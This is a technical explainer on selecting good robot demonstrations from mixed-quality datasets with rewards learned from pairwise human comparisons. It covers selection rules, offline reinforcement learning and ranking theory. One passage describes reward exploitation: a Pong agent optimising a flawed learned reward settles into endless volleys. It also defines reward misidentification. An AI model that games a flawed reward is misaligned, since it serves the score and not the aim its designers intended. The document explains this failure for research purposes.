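# Selecting expert demonstrations from mixed-quality data with a reward learned from preferences: methods and failure modes

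## The problem and its basic terms

Imitation learning trains a robot, or any other agent that acts step by step, on recordings of someone doing the task. It depends on good recordings, but large collections are rarely good throughout because their contributors differ in skill. One remedy is to have judges compare recordings two at a time and pick the better one. A program then fits a scoring function to their choices, and the robot trains only on the recordings that score highest.

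For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues had six people steer a simulated robot arm by smartphone and took 50 recordings from each for most tasks. Two of the operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. In one task, Square, the arm has to pick up a square nut and put it over a rod. A simple policy trained on the 100 recordings from the experienced pair succeeded in 58.7% of its attempts. When the researchers doubled the data by adding the 100 recordings from the inexperienced pair, the success rate fell to 46.7%.

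All 300 recordings for a task end in success, according to *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), a robot-learning paper that still uses the collection. But the inexperienced operators took longer, averaging 357 time steps on Square compared with 185 for the experienced ones. A policy that imitates the slow recordings learns their detours and fumbles along with the task.

A cruder test by Mandlekar and colleagues shows the copying more clearly. An experienced operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one placing a drinks can in its bin and the other tossing it out of the workspace. When trained on all 200 recordings, the simple policy succeeded 64% of the time, and a policy with a memory of earlier steps succeeded 70% of the time. The policy with memory succeeds almost every time when trained on 100 good recordings of the same task, so discarding the bad half should recover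 most of the loss.

Weak recordings can still help some learners, though. On Square, the same 100 recordings that hurt the simple policy improved the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. Discarding data can therefore reduce performance, by an amount that depends on the learner.

### Behaviour cloning and the missing reward

At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$, which might consist of its joint angles and the position of the nut. It takes an action $a_t$, such as a small movement of the gripper. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, also called a demonstration here, is one recorded attempt from start to finish. A segment is a short stretch cut from a trajectory, and the pool is the whole uncurated collection of trajectories.

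Behaviour cloning is supervised learning on these recordings. It adjusts the policy until the action it predicts in each recorded state is close to the one the demonstrator took, for instance by minimising the squared difference:

$$\min_\pi \sum_{(s,a)} \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2$$

This sum gives every recorded step equal weight, including mistakes. When demonstrators act differently in the same state, minimizing it can produce an action that none of them took. For example, if the gripper moves two centimetres left from some state in half the recordings and two centimetres right in the other half, the squared error is smallest when the gripper stays still.

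The sum includes no measure of quality. The true return, $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$, measures quality as the total of the real task reward over a trajectory. If the true returns were known, selection would be simple. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe the method in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, which is to sort the trajectories by return, keep the top $k$ per cent, and run behaviour cloning on those.

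Usually nobody has the true returns. A reward has to be a formula over things the robot can sense, and for many tasks no one knows how to write it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Engineers can often write a test for success, but that is too coarse for a pool like the one above. All 300 Square recordings end with the nut on the rod, so a reward of 1 for success gives them all the same return. Discounting, which shrinks later rewards, would break the ties by speed alone, and a fast recording can still be rough.

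Another option is to label progress throughout each attempt. This is easy for an expert recording, where progress can be assumed to rise in a straight line from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robometer* that this does not work for failed attempts, where progress may rise and fall and a label for each moment is costly and poorly defined. It is still possible to judge which of two attempts went better.

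### Why judges compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues asked judges to compare recordings instead of scoring each one because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, especially when judging simulated robots. This is probably because people use number scales differently, so that one judge's 6 out of 10 is another's 8, while choosing the better of two recordings requires no shared scale.

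The cleanest test of this comes from outside robotics. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. Agreement between experts was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The experts made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports that comparisons produced better agreement and were faster to make.

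Speed is a weaker argument for comparisons than consistency. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) attributes the popularity of comparisons to the assumption that people find them easier, but one direct test found the opposite. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) had 20 people judge clips of simulated robots, each one to two seconds long. Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons, and described rating as less demanding. However, the ratings were only "good" or "bad", which is much simpler than a ten-point scale, and each comparison involved two clips, so participants judged more clips per minute when comparing (about 17). White and colleagues also note that a judge who prefers A to B cannot indicate that both are bad.

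### The Bradley–Terry model

A learned reward $\hat r$ is a function, normally a neural network, that gives each step a number. The score of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers, $\hat S(\tau) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$. To fit $\hat r$ to the judges' answers one needs an assumption about how scores produce answers, and nearly everyone uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Christiano and colleagues apply it to trajectory segments:

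$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\hat S(\tau_1)}}{e^{\hat S(\tau_1)} + e^{\hat S(\tau_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat S(\tau_1) - \hat S(\tau_2))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $\tau_1$. If $\tau_1$ scores 3 and the other recording scores 1, then $e^3 \approx 20.09$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the probability is $20.09 / (20.09 + 2.72) \approx 0.88$.

Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ to make the cross-entropy loss small:

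$$L(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\, \mu_1 \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1) \,\big]$$

The sum runs over all comparisons. If the judge prefers $\tau_1$, then $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$; for a tie, both are one half. Christiano and colleagues drop pairs that the judge could not compare. In the example, a judge who picks the recording with score 3 adds $-\log 0.88 \approx 0.13$ to the loss, and a judge who picks the other adds about 2.13. Gradient descent widens the gap between the two scores in the first case and narrows it in the second. The gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

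Judges compare whole recordings, but their choices can still train a reward for each step because a recording's score is the sum of $\hat r$ over its steps. If steps where the gripper drops the nut appear mostly in losing recordings, lowering $\hat r$ on those steps reduces the loss.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. A score therefore has no absolute meaning, and the highest-scoring recording in a poor pool may still be poor.

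If the judges compare only segments of equal length, adding 0.01 to $\hat r$ at every step changes none of the predicted probabilities, so the comparisons cannot determine whether to include that constant. But when a program sums $\hat r$ over whole recordings, the constant favors longer ones. A 357-step recording gains 1.72 on a 185-step one, nearly the whole gap in the worked example, and the ranking may flip. Christiano and colleagues shift their learned rewards to an average of zero by convention, because the data do not fix the level. Liang and colleagues guard against a related problem by sampling the same number of frames from every recording, so that their model cannot use length as a stand-in for quality.

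### From pool to policy in five steps

1. Researchers collect the pool. They need the actions as well as the states, since cloning has to predict actions later; video alone is not enough.

2. Judges compare some of the pairs. A pool of $m$ recordings contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, which soon becomes too many. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, full coverage of the robot's possible settings took 153 comparisons, and the researchers imposed a 30-minute limit to prevent extreme fatigue. For 300 recordings the number is 44,850, or some 86 hours at the pace White and colleagues measured with very short clips. So judges see a sample. The pairs can be random, or a program can pick those on which several separately trained reward networks disagree most. Christiano and colleagues tried the disagreement rule and found that it made matters worse in some tasks.

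3. A program fits the learned reward by minimising the loss above. It keeps back part of the comparisons to check that $\hat r$ predicts answers it has not trained on.

4. The program scores every recording and ranks the pool, including recordings that no judge has seen. Most of the saving in labour comes from this step. It also carries any mistake in $\hat r$ across the whole pool.

5. A selection rule turns the scores into a training set by keeping, dropping or weighting data, and behaviour cloning runs on the result. Keeping the top third is a selection rule.

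Experiments often change this procedure in two ways. A scripted judge, which is a program that answers from the true reward, may replace the person in step 2. It costs little, is not subject to fatigue, and makes no errors unless the experimenter adds them. Oracle selection skips the comparisons and picks recordings by their true quality labels. It serves as an upper reference because it shows how much a perfect ranking would have gained.

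### Choosing and optimising

The reward learned for ranking demonstrations can also serve as the target of reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out behaviour and changes to raise its score. Liang and colleagues use one model for both purposes, though the two uses require very different things of it.

Selection picks the recordings with high $\hat S(\tau)$ from a finite pool. Reinforcement learning searches over everything the robot is able to do for the policy with the highest expected score, $\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[\hat S(\tau)]$. If $\hat r$ is badly wrong about some behaviour that never occurs in the pool, selection is unaffected, but reinforcement learning may find that behaviour precisely because the error gives it a high score.

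Christiano and colleagues saw this happen in the video game Pong. They fitted a reward to comparisons gathered only at the start of training, then let the agent optimise it. The reward captured the aim of not losing points but not the aim of winning them, and the agent sometimes settled into endless volleys that repeated the same sequence. They fixed this by collecting comparisons throughout training, so that judges saw the agent's new behaviour. This is unnecessary when ranking a fixed pool of demonstrations, because ranking produces no new behaviour.

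Selection can still fail badly. In the drinks-can test, an upside-down ranking would select 100 recordings of a can flying out of the workspace. But the selected data can be no worse than the worst recordings in the pool. Cloning also roughly limits how good the policy can be, because it ties the policy to what the demonstrators did. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) wanted a policy that outperforms every demonstration it learned from, so they chose reinforcement learning in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

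Noise, bias and exploitation can each spoil a ranking. Noise is random error, such as a misclick or a guess between two similar clips, and it averages out over more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allow for it by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.88 in the worked example to about 0.84. Bias is systematic error in which the score favours some feature other than quality, and more comparisons of the same kind reinforce it. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), on language models as evaluators, lists a preference for longer answers and a sensitivity to the order of presentation among the biases that comparisons tend to bring out. Exploitation occurs when a learning algorithm, or a person who supplies recordings, seeks high scores and finds behaviour that scores well because the score is wrong.

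Bias and exploitation can combine to produce a failure that step 3 misses. The held-out comparisons used in that step come from the same pool as the rest, so if long recordings happen to be worse throughout the pool, a reward that only penalises length will pass the check. Researchers call it reward misidentification when a learned reward predicts held-out comparisons well but produces bad behaviour once a policy optimises it.

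## Turning scores into a training set

Once every recording has a score, a selection rule determines which recordings the policy learns from and how much weight each one gets. The choice of rule matters even when the ranking is perfect, because training on a few excellent recordings produces a different policy than training on many decent ones. When the ranking contains mistakes, the rule also determines how much harm each mistake does.

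### Cuts and weights

The simplest rule keeps the $k$ recordings with the highest scores. Write $\tau_{(1)}$ for the highest-scoring recording, $\tau_{(2)}$ for the next, and so on:

$$D_k = \{\tau_{(1)}, \tau_{(2)}, \ldots, \tau_{(k)}\}$$

Keeping the top $k$ per cent of a pool of $m$ recordings is the same rule with $km/100$ in place of $k$. A threshold rule keeps everything that scores above a fixed number $\kappa$:

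$$D_\kappa = \{\tau : \hat S(\tau) > \kappa\}$$

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) state their filter in this form in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, although their score is not a learned reward. The score is high when the actions in a recording are easy to predict from the states but varied overall. The two rules keep the same recordings if the threshold is set at the right quantile of the scores. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) sets it this way to drop a chosen fraction of a pool.

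Selecting the top $k$ returns $k$ recordings however poor the pool is, while a score threshold $\kappa$ may return none. But Bradley–Terry scores have no absolute level, so $\kappa$ must be chosen again for each fitted reward.

Weighting avoids a sharp line between the last recording kept and the first one dropped. The usual choice is exponential, with a constant $\beta > 0$ that controls how steeply the weights fall:

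$$w_i = \frac{e^{\hat S(\tau_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\hat S(\tau_j)/\beta}}$$

Cao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, obtain these weights from an explicit goal. They want a high expected score, but they also want the weight spread over many recordings. Entropy, $H(w) = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i$, measures the spread: it is 0 when one recording has all the weight and $\log m$ when all $m$ share it equally. The goal is then

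$$\max_w \; \sum_i w_i \hat S(\tau_i) + \beta H(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

To solve it, attach a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $w_i$ to zero:

$$\hat S(\tau_i) - \beta(\log w_i + 1) - \lambda = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad \log w_i = \frac{\hat S(\tau_i)}{\beta} - \Big(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

The bracket is the same for every recording, so $w_i$ is proportional to $e^{\hat S(\tau_i)/\beta}$, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add to one. Because entropy is strictly concave, these weights are the only maximum.

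A $\beta$ near zero puts almost all the weight on the top recording, and a large $\beta$ makes the weights nearly equal. The ratio of two weights is $e^{(\hat S(\tau_i) - \hat S(\tau_j))/\beta}$, which at $\beta = 1$ equals the Bradley–Terry odds that a judge prefers $\tau_i$ over $\tau_j$. Scores are sums over hundreds of steps, so gaps of 50 are quite possible. At $\beta = 1$, a gap that large amounts to copying a single recording, so a sensible $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores.

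Behaviour cloning then minimises a weighted loss:

$$\min_\pi \sum_i w_i \, \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t} \lVert \pi(s_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of steps in recording $i$. Without the division by $T_i$, a 357-step recording would count almost twice as much as a 185-step one of equal weight. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (Sirigiri, de Lara and colleagues, 2026) includes this division in its cloning loss.

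### A worked example

The effective number of demonstrations, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ sum to 1, shows how concentrated the weights are. It equals $k$ when $k$ demonstrations share the weight equally. Suppose ten demonstrations have scores 9, 8, 8, 6, 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0, and one of the two scored 8 is actually bad. Keeping only the top three, with equal weights, gives an effective number of 3, and the bad demonstration gets a third of the weight.

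| Rule | Weight on the bad demonstration | Effective number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten | 10.0% | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Top 3 (or top 30%) | 33.3% | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Top 5 | 20.0% | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| Score of 5 or more | 16.7% | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 1$ | 20.1% | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Exponential, $\beta = 5$ | 16.2% | 7.8 | 6.3 |

The strict cut gives the bad demonstration the most weight, at a third of its training set. Top 5 and $\beta = 1$ give it almost the same weight as each other, but $\beta = 1$ has about half the effective number of demonstrations, because 54.6% of its weight falls on the demonstration scored 9. Top 5 also has to break a tie between the two demonstrations scored 5, while the threshold keeps both.

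None of the rules can tell the bad demonstration scored 8 from the good one, since both have the same score. A looser rule can only dilute the error by giving more weight to demonstrations with lower scores. With $\beta = 5$, the three demonstrations scored 2, 1 and 0 get 12.1% of the weight, against less than 0.1% with $\beta = 1$. A very small $\beta$ also reduces the weight on the bad demonstration, to 10.6% at $\beta = 0.5$, but the effective number of demonstrations is then 1.6, and the quality of the training set depends mostly on whether the demonstration scored 9 is really good.

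### Segments and single actions

A recording can contain an excellent grasp and a poor placement, and a rule for whole recordings must keep or discard both. One can instead apply the same formulas to shorter segments, keeping a segment $\sigma$ if $\hat S(\sigma) > \kappa$ or giving it weight $e^{\hat S(\sigma)/\beta}$ before normalising. At the extreme, each action gets its own weight.

The score is less reliable for shorter pieces of a recording. Comparing two whole recordings constrains only the sum of $\hat r$ over each, and many ways of dividing that sum among the steps fit the judge's answers equally well. Difficulty also varies within a task. On Square, Hejna and colleagues found that their score was high while the arm moved freely and lowest around the grasp, between roughly steps 50 and 75, even for the better operators. The exact moment to close the gripper is hard to predict. A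 filter on single steps would therefore delete the part of the task that matters most, so they average the score over the whole recording.

Another difficulty is that the reward for a step covers only that step. Moving the gripper towards the nut may earn almost nothing, though nothing else works without it. Gammelli and colleagues describe the standard answer, which is to weight actions by their advantage:

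$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions the policy might take there. Weighting the cloning loss by the advantage, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, gives $-A(s,a)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, summed over the data. An action that is worse than average gets a negative weight, which pushes its probability down without limit. Replacing $A$ with $e^{A/\beta}$ keeps every weight positive. Estimating $Q$ is hard, and most of the work in offline reinforcement learning goes into it.

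### Quality against quantity

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, define what an ideal filter would do. From a pool $D$, it would remove the set $X$ of $k$ recordings whose absence leaves the best policy:

$$X^\star = \arg\max_{X \subseteq D,\, |X| = k} J\big(\pi_{D \setminus X}\big)$$

Here $J$ is the expected true return and $\pi_{D \setminus X}$ is the policy cloned from the remaining recordings. There are more than $10^{81}$ ways to remove 100 recordings from 300, too many to search exhaustively. Ranking avoids this search by valuing each recording on its own, so it values the twentieth near-identical good recording about as highly as the first, even though the twentieth adds much less.

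The shortcut can still work well. Agia and colleagues estimate how much each recording contributed to a trained policy's successes and failures, and they report state-of-the-art results on simulated tasks after training on less than 33% of the data. They also found that choosing recordings by plausible measures of quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing them at random.

Hejna and colleagues found that filtering beat training on everything by more than 10% on a simulated task of moving a can between bins. They also recorded 60 attempts at putting a pen in a cup with a physical robot, half of them deliberately poor. Training on the filtered half worked much better than training on a random half, but training on all 60 worked slightly better still. The researchers suggest that the policy needed more examples to learn to interpret images in this harder task. They ran only 15 trials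 per policy, so one success changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points, and the small advantage of the full set is weak evidence that using all the data is better. The larger gap between the filtered and random halves is more convincing evidence that quality mattered.

### What a cut removes

Suppose that in the worked example the demonstrations scored 5, 5 and 4 are the only ones in which the nut starts on the left of the table. They may be competent and score lower only because the arm has further to travel. Keeping the top 3 removes all of them, so the policy is trained without any example of a nut on the left. Keeping the top 5 retains one. Weighting with $\beta = 1$ gives them 2.4% of the total weight, while $\beta = 5$ gives them 25%, close to their 30% share of the pool.

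Ranking recordings only against others with similar starting positions would avoid this, as would handling coverage and quality separately. *EgoGuide* (2026) takes the second approach during data collection. Before each recording, its software estimates whether the starting state would extend the existing data's coverage, and it checks quality only afterwards.

Sirigiri and colleagues select for variety alone. They compute the similarity of every pair of recordings and pick a subset with high entropy, meaning little duplication. On three of four physical tasks, the chosen subset did better than the full dataset. Across their simulated datasets, entropy correlated with success at 0.74 to 1.00. However, the subsets differed in size and larger subsets have higher entropy, so some of that correlation probably reflects quantity. On Square, selecting for variety was slightly but consistently better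 than choosing at random when all the recordings came from proficient operators. With operators of mixed skill, the results overlapped, as one would expect if variety cannot make up for poor quality.

The same caution applies to *Self-evolved Imitation Learning in Simulated World* (2025), in which Ye, Cen and colleagues let a policy produce its own new demonstrations in simulation. They compared selecting demonstrations at random, selecting those most like the expert's, and selecting those least like the expert's. The least similar demonstrations trained the best policies. But every candidate had already completed the task, so the researchers were selecting for variety among demonstrations that had passed a quality filter. In an unfiltered pool, the demonstrations least like the expert's would include the worst ones.

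Losing a style can sometimes improve the policy. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) point out that some strategies in a mixed pool are unreliable, or too rare for the policy to learn properly, and that the policy fails when it tries them. Removing such recordings raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points over training on the whole pool. They identified the recordings by observing which of the policy's own attempts failed, information that a ranking of the pool does not provide.

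Recoveries are the hardest case. A recording in which the operator drops the nut and picks it up again will usually score below one with no drop, yet it may be the only example of what to do after a drop. A cloned policy's small errors carry it into states the demonstrators never visited, where it makes larger errors. Researchers call this covariate shift. *EgoRecovery* (2026) describes policies trained only on successes as doing well from clean starting states and getting worse once they drift.

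The most direct test is in *RoboFailAtlas* (2026). The researchers trained a policy on a physical robot to stack blocks and to place a block in a basket, then collected two more sets of data. One contained ordinary successes. In the other, an operator took over after the policy had missed a grasp, dropped the object or placed it badly, and finished the task. With equal amounts of added data and training, the corrections helped more than the ordinary successes. *RaC* (2025) likewise treats recovery as a separate skill and collects more demonstrations of it.

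These corrections begin after the mistake, whereas a recording of an accidental recovery in a mixed pool also includes the mistake. Cloning the whole recording teaches the policy to drop the nut as well as to pick it up. This is the best argument for selecting segments, since a good segment rule would cut the drop and keep the rest. Such a rule requires a reward that is accurate over short stretches, including those that start from a failure.

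### Learning from rejected recordings

Rejected recordings still show what poor behaviour looks like, so one option is to keep the whole pool and label each recording with its total reward, $\omega$. Gammelli and colleagues describe policies of the form $\pi(a \mid s, \omega)$, which are trained on every recording. At run time, the operator sets $\omega$ to a high value. The Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent states, actions and a target return, works this way.

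The gain from the extra data seems modest. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained the Decision Transformer either on whole pools or on only the best recordings. The whole pool gave a slightly higher average score on simulated walking and running tasks, 75.4 against 72.9. On two robot-arm tasks, the filtered data gave a slightly higher success rate, 0.91 against 0.86.

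Other methods learn what to avoid from recordings that someone has marked as unacceptable. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) assumes 50 marked recordings and 200 unlabelled ones that mix acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. In its simulations, a robot must move fast within a speed limit or navigate without touching hazards. The marked recordings all earn high reward but break the safety limits, so they show skilled but unsafe behaviour.

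An obvious approach is to treat every unlabelled recording as better than every marked one and fit a Bradley–Terry model. But many of those comparisons are wrong, because some unlabelled recordings are just as unsafe. SafeMIL compares groups of $K$ recordings instead. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled recordings is acceptable, a random group contains at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^K$$

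For $\alpha = 0.1$, this is 10% for a single recording, 81% for a group of 16 and 99.9% for a group of 64. The method fits a cost $\hat c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 so that marked groups have a higher average total cost than unlabelled groups. It then clones the unlabelled recordings with weights $e^{-\hat C(\tau)/\beta}$, where $\hat C(\tau)$ is the total discounted cost of recording $\tau$. This is the exponential rule with cost in place of score.

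Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL's median safety result was 3.7 times better than the best alternative's, with no loss of reward. On one navigation task, however, the obvious approach produced a safer policy. On the two tasks where they tried it, weighting each action separately by $1 - \hat c(s,a)$ worked about as well as weighting whole recordings.

Their later method discards and down-weights nothing. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, also learn a cost from marked recordings, but use it to estimate $Q_c(s,a)$, the total future cost of an action. The policy then minimises

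$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s, \pi(s))\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is now the strength of a penalty. The first term clones the whole unlabelled pool and the second steers the policy away from actions that lead to trouble later. OSIL beat the best alternative on safety by a factor of nearly 2.8, averaged over six simulated tasks. Its results got worse as the number of marked recordings fell from 50 to 5, because fewer kinds of bad behaviour were represented. It also assumes that most of the pool earns high reward, which is often untrue of a pool that needs filtering for skill.

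If the bad examples for such a method come from the bottom of a learned ranking, their labels come from the same reward that produced the ranking. In the worked example, marking the demonstrations scored 2, 1 and 0 as bad does little to expose the bad demonstration scored 8. A person who watches the top few and marks the bad one adds information that the score lacked, and the learned cost may then identify similar demonstrations elsewhere in the pool.

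### Filtered cloning or offline reinforcement learning

Suppose one operator grasps the nut in 20 steps and takes 60 to place it, while another takes 60 to grasp it and 20 to place it. With a reward of −1 per step, both recordings score −80. Combining the fast grasp with the fast placement would give a 40-step solution, but a filter on whole recordings can't keep either fast segment without also keeping the slow one from the same recording.

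Offline reinforcement learning can find it. These methods learn from a fixed dataset, without new trials, by estimating values backwards through time:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$, set to 1 in this example, discounts later rewards. Once the nut is in the gripper, the fastest recorded placement takes 20 steps, so that state is worth −20. The fast grasp takes 20 steps to reach that state, so it is worth −40, even though the rest of its recording went badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls combining parts of different recordings in this way trajectory stitching. It works only if the recordings pass through the same or similar states.

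The maximum in that formula is also a weakness. It ranges over actions that nobody took, and an overestimate for any of them spreads backwards to earlier states. Conservative methods subtract a penalty where data are scarce. In 2022 Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared such a method with cloning mathematically. For tasks with finitely many states and a total reward of at most 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most about

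$$\text{cloning: } (C^* - 1)H + \frac{|\mathcal S| H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^* |\mathcal S| H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|\mathcal S| H}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of recorded steps, $H$ is the length of the task and $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. $C^*$ measures how thinly the data cover what the best policy does. It is 1 when the data come from that policy and larger otherwise. As $N$ grows, both terms for offline reinforcement learning go to zero, but the first term for cloning does not shrink, so more mixed data will not fix a cloned policy. With perfect data that term is zero, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can then improve on cloning in general.

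In this formula, a good filter brings $C^*$ closer to 1 but reduces $N$. $C^*$ becomes infinite if a filter removes every example of a situation the best policy must pass through.

In their experiments, offline reinforcement learning clearly beat cloning, including versions that used the rewards, when rewards were sparse or the data noisy. Later comparisons are less favourable. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that Conservative Q-Learning, a standard offline method, was best when the environment was highly random and the data poor, but that cloning and the Decision Transformer were preferable for long tasks and for human data. In 2025, Omori and colleagues reran that study's sparse-reward tests and added filtered cloning, which used only the top 10% of recordings by return, or only the successes where the reward was success or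 failure.

| Method | Walking and running (average score) | Lifting a cube | Moving a can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, all data | 38.7 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 40.8 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Filtered cloning | 78.2 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Filtered cloning also slightly outperformed the Decision Transformer overall, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. The 244 successes among the 1,500 cube recordings were enough to train on. Results on human data are similar. In experiments by Mandlekar and colleagues, imitation solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods could not, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026).

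Two features of the 2025 test limit what it implies for learned rewards. First, it used oracle selection, filtering the data by true returns. Second, Omori and colleagues gave the reward only at the end of each recording, which makes it hard to propagate value estimates back to earlier steps. A reward learned from comparisons provides a number at every step, and they note that with rewards at every step, Conservative Q-Learning does beat the Decision Transformer on the walking and running tasks.

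Filtered cloning is therefore a sound first choice when the pool contains enough complete, good recordings to cover the situations the robot will meet. Offline reinforcement learning works better when only parts of recordings are good and those parts share states. However, it relies more heavily on the learned reward, because its backward calculation uses the reward at every step, while filtering depends only on ranking the recordings' total rewards roughly correctly.

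## Mathematical results on ranking and selection

Filtering needs only a roughly correct ranking. Under exact assumptions, researchers have answered several mathematical questions about how accurate a ranking the comparisons can support and how much harm its errors do.

### Each comparison rules out half of the possible rewards

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\hat r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of measurements of the state and $w$ holds the weight on each. The score of a recording is then $w \cdot \Phi(\tau)$, where $\Phi(\tau)$ adds up the features over all its steps. If a judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, the weights must satisfy

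$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(\tau_1) - \Phi(\tau_2)\big) > 0$$

The weight vectors that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Mathematicians call such a region a half-space.

For example, a reward might use two features, centimetres of progress towards the rod and the number of times the gripper drops the nut. Recording A has 8 cm and two drops, B has 5 cm and none, and C has 9 cm and one. If a judge prefers B to A, then $-3w_1 - 2w_2 > 0$, and if the judge also prefers C to B, then $4w_1 + w_2 > 0$. Together these inequalities make $w_1$ positive and mean that one drop offsets between 1.5 and 4 cm of progress. The first answer leaves 180 of the 360 degrees in which $w$ could point, and the second leaves just under 20. A third pair whose features differ in the same proportion as those of A and B would rule out no further directions.

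Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, use half-spaces to explain why rankings help. Their method, D-REX, produces its own ranked recordings by adding more and more noise to a cloned policy. They define reward ambiguity, $G$, as the volume of weight vectors (of length at most 1) that fit the data. Their Proposition 2 compares knowing only the best policy $\pi^*$ with knowing the ranking of every policy:

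$$G(H_{\pi^*}) \ge G(H_{\text{ranked}})$$

$H$ is the set of reward weights consistent with the known comparisons between policies. Knowing only which policy is best restricts $H$ to an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other policy. Knowing the full ranking adds a half-space for each pair of those other policies, so the volume of $H$ stays the same or shrinks.

The proposition allows the two sides to be equal, and it requires a complete, error-free ranking. Still, a filter depends on the additional half-spaces. A reward of 1 for the best recording and 0 for all others identifies the best one, but it cannot select the top third because all the other recordings are tied.

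### How many comparisons are enough

Corollary 1 of the same paper gives the number of random half-spaces that suffice to reduce ambiguity by $x$ per cent:

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

Each comparison removes half of the wrong rewards that remain, so a 99% reduction requires $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ comparisons, which rounds up to seven. After seven, 1/128 of the wrong rewards remain, or 0.8%.

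The corollary assumes that the true reward is linear in known features, that every answer is correct, and that the half-spaces are a uniform random sample of all those the true reward implies. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample them this way in practice.

Even with random half-spaces, the halving is too optimistic. The proof treats every surviving wrong reward as equally likely to fail the next comparison. But a reward that points only a small angle $\theta$ away from the true one disagrees with it on a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of random half-spaces, so near misses tend to survive. With two features, the expected share of directions left after $k$ comparisons is

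$$\int_0^1 (1-u)^k \, du = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Seven comparisons therefore leave 12.5%, and a 99% reduction takes 99 of them.

With 100 features, the volume removed is a poor measure of accuracy. Seven random cuts remove about 99% of the volume, because nearly all directions are almost at right angles to the true one and each cut removes about half of them. But a reward picked at random from the remaining 1% is still almost at right angles to the true one, and it would predict the next random comparison correctly only about 51% of the time.

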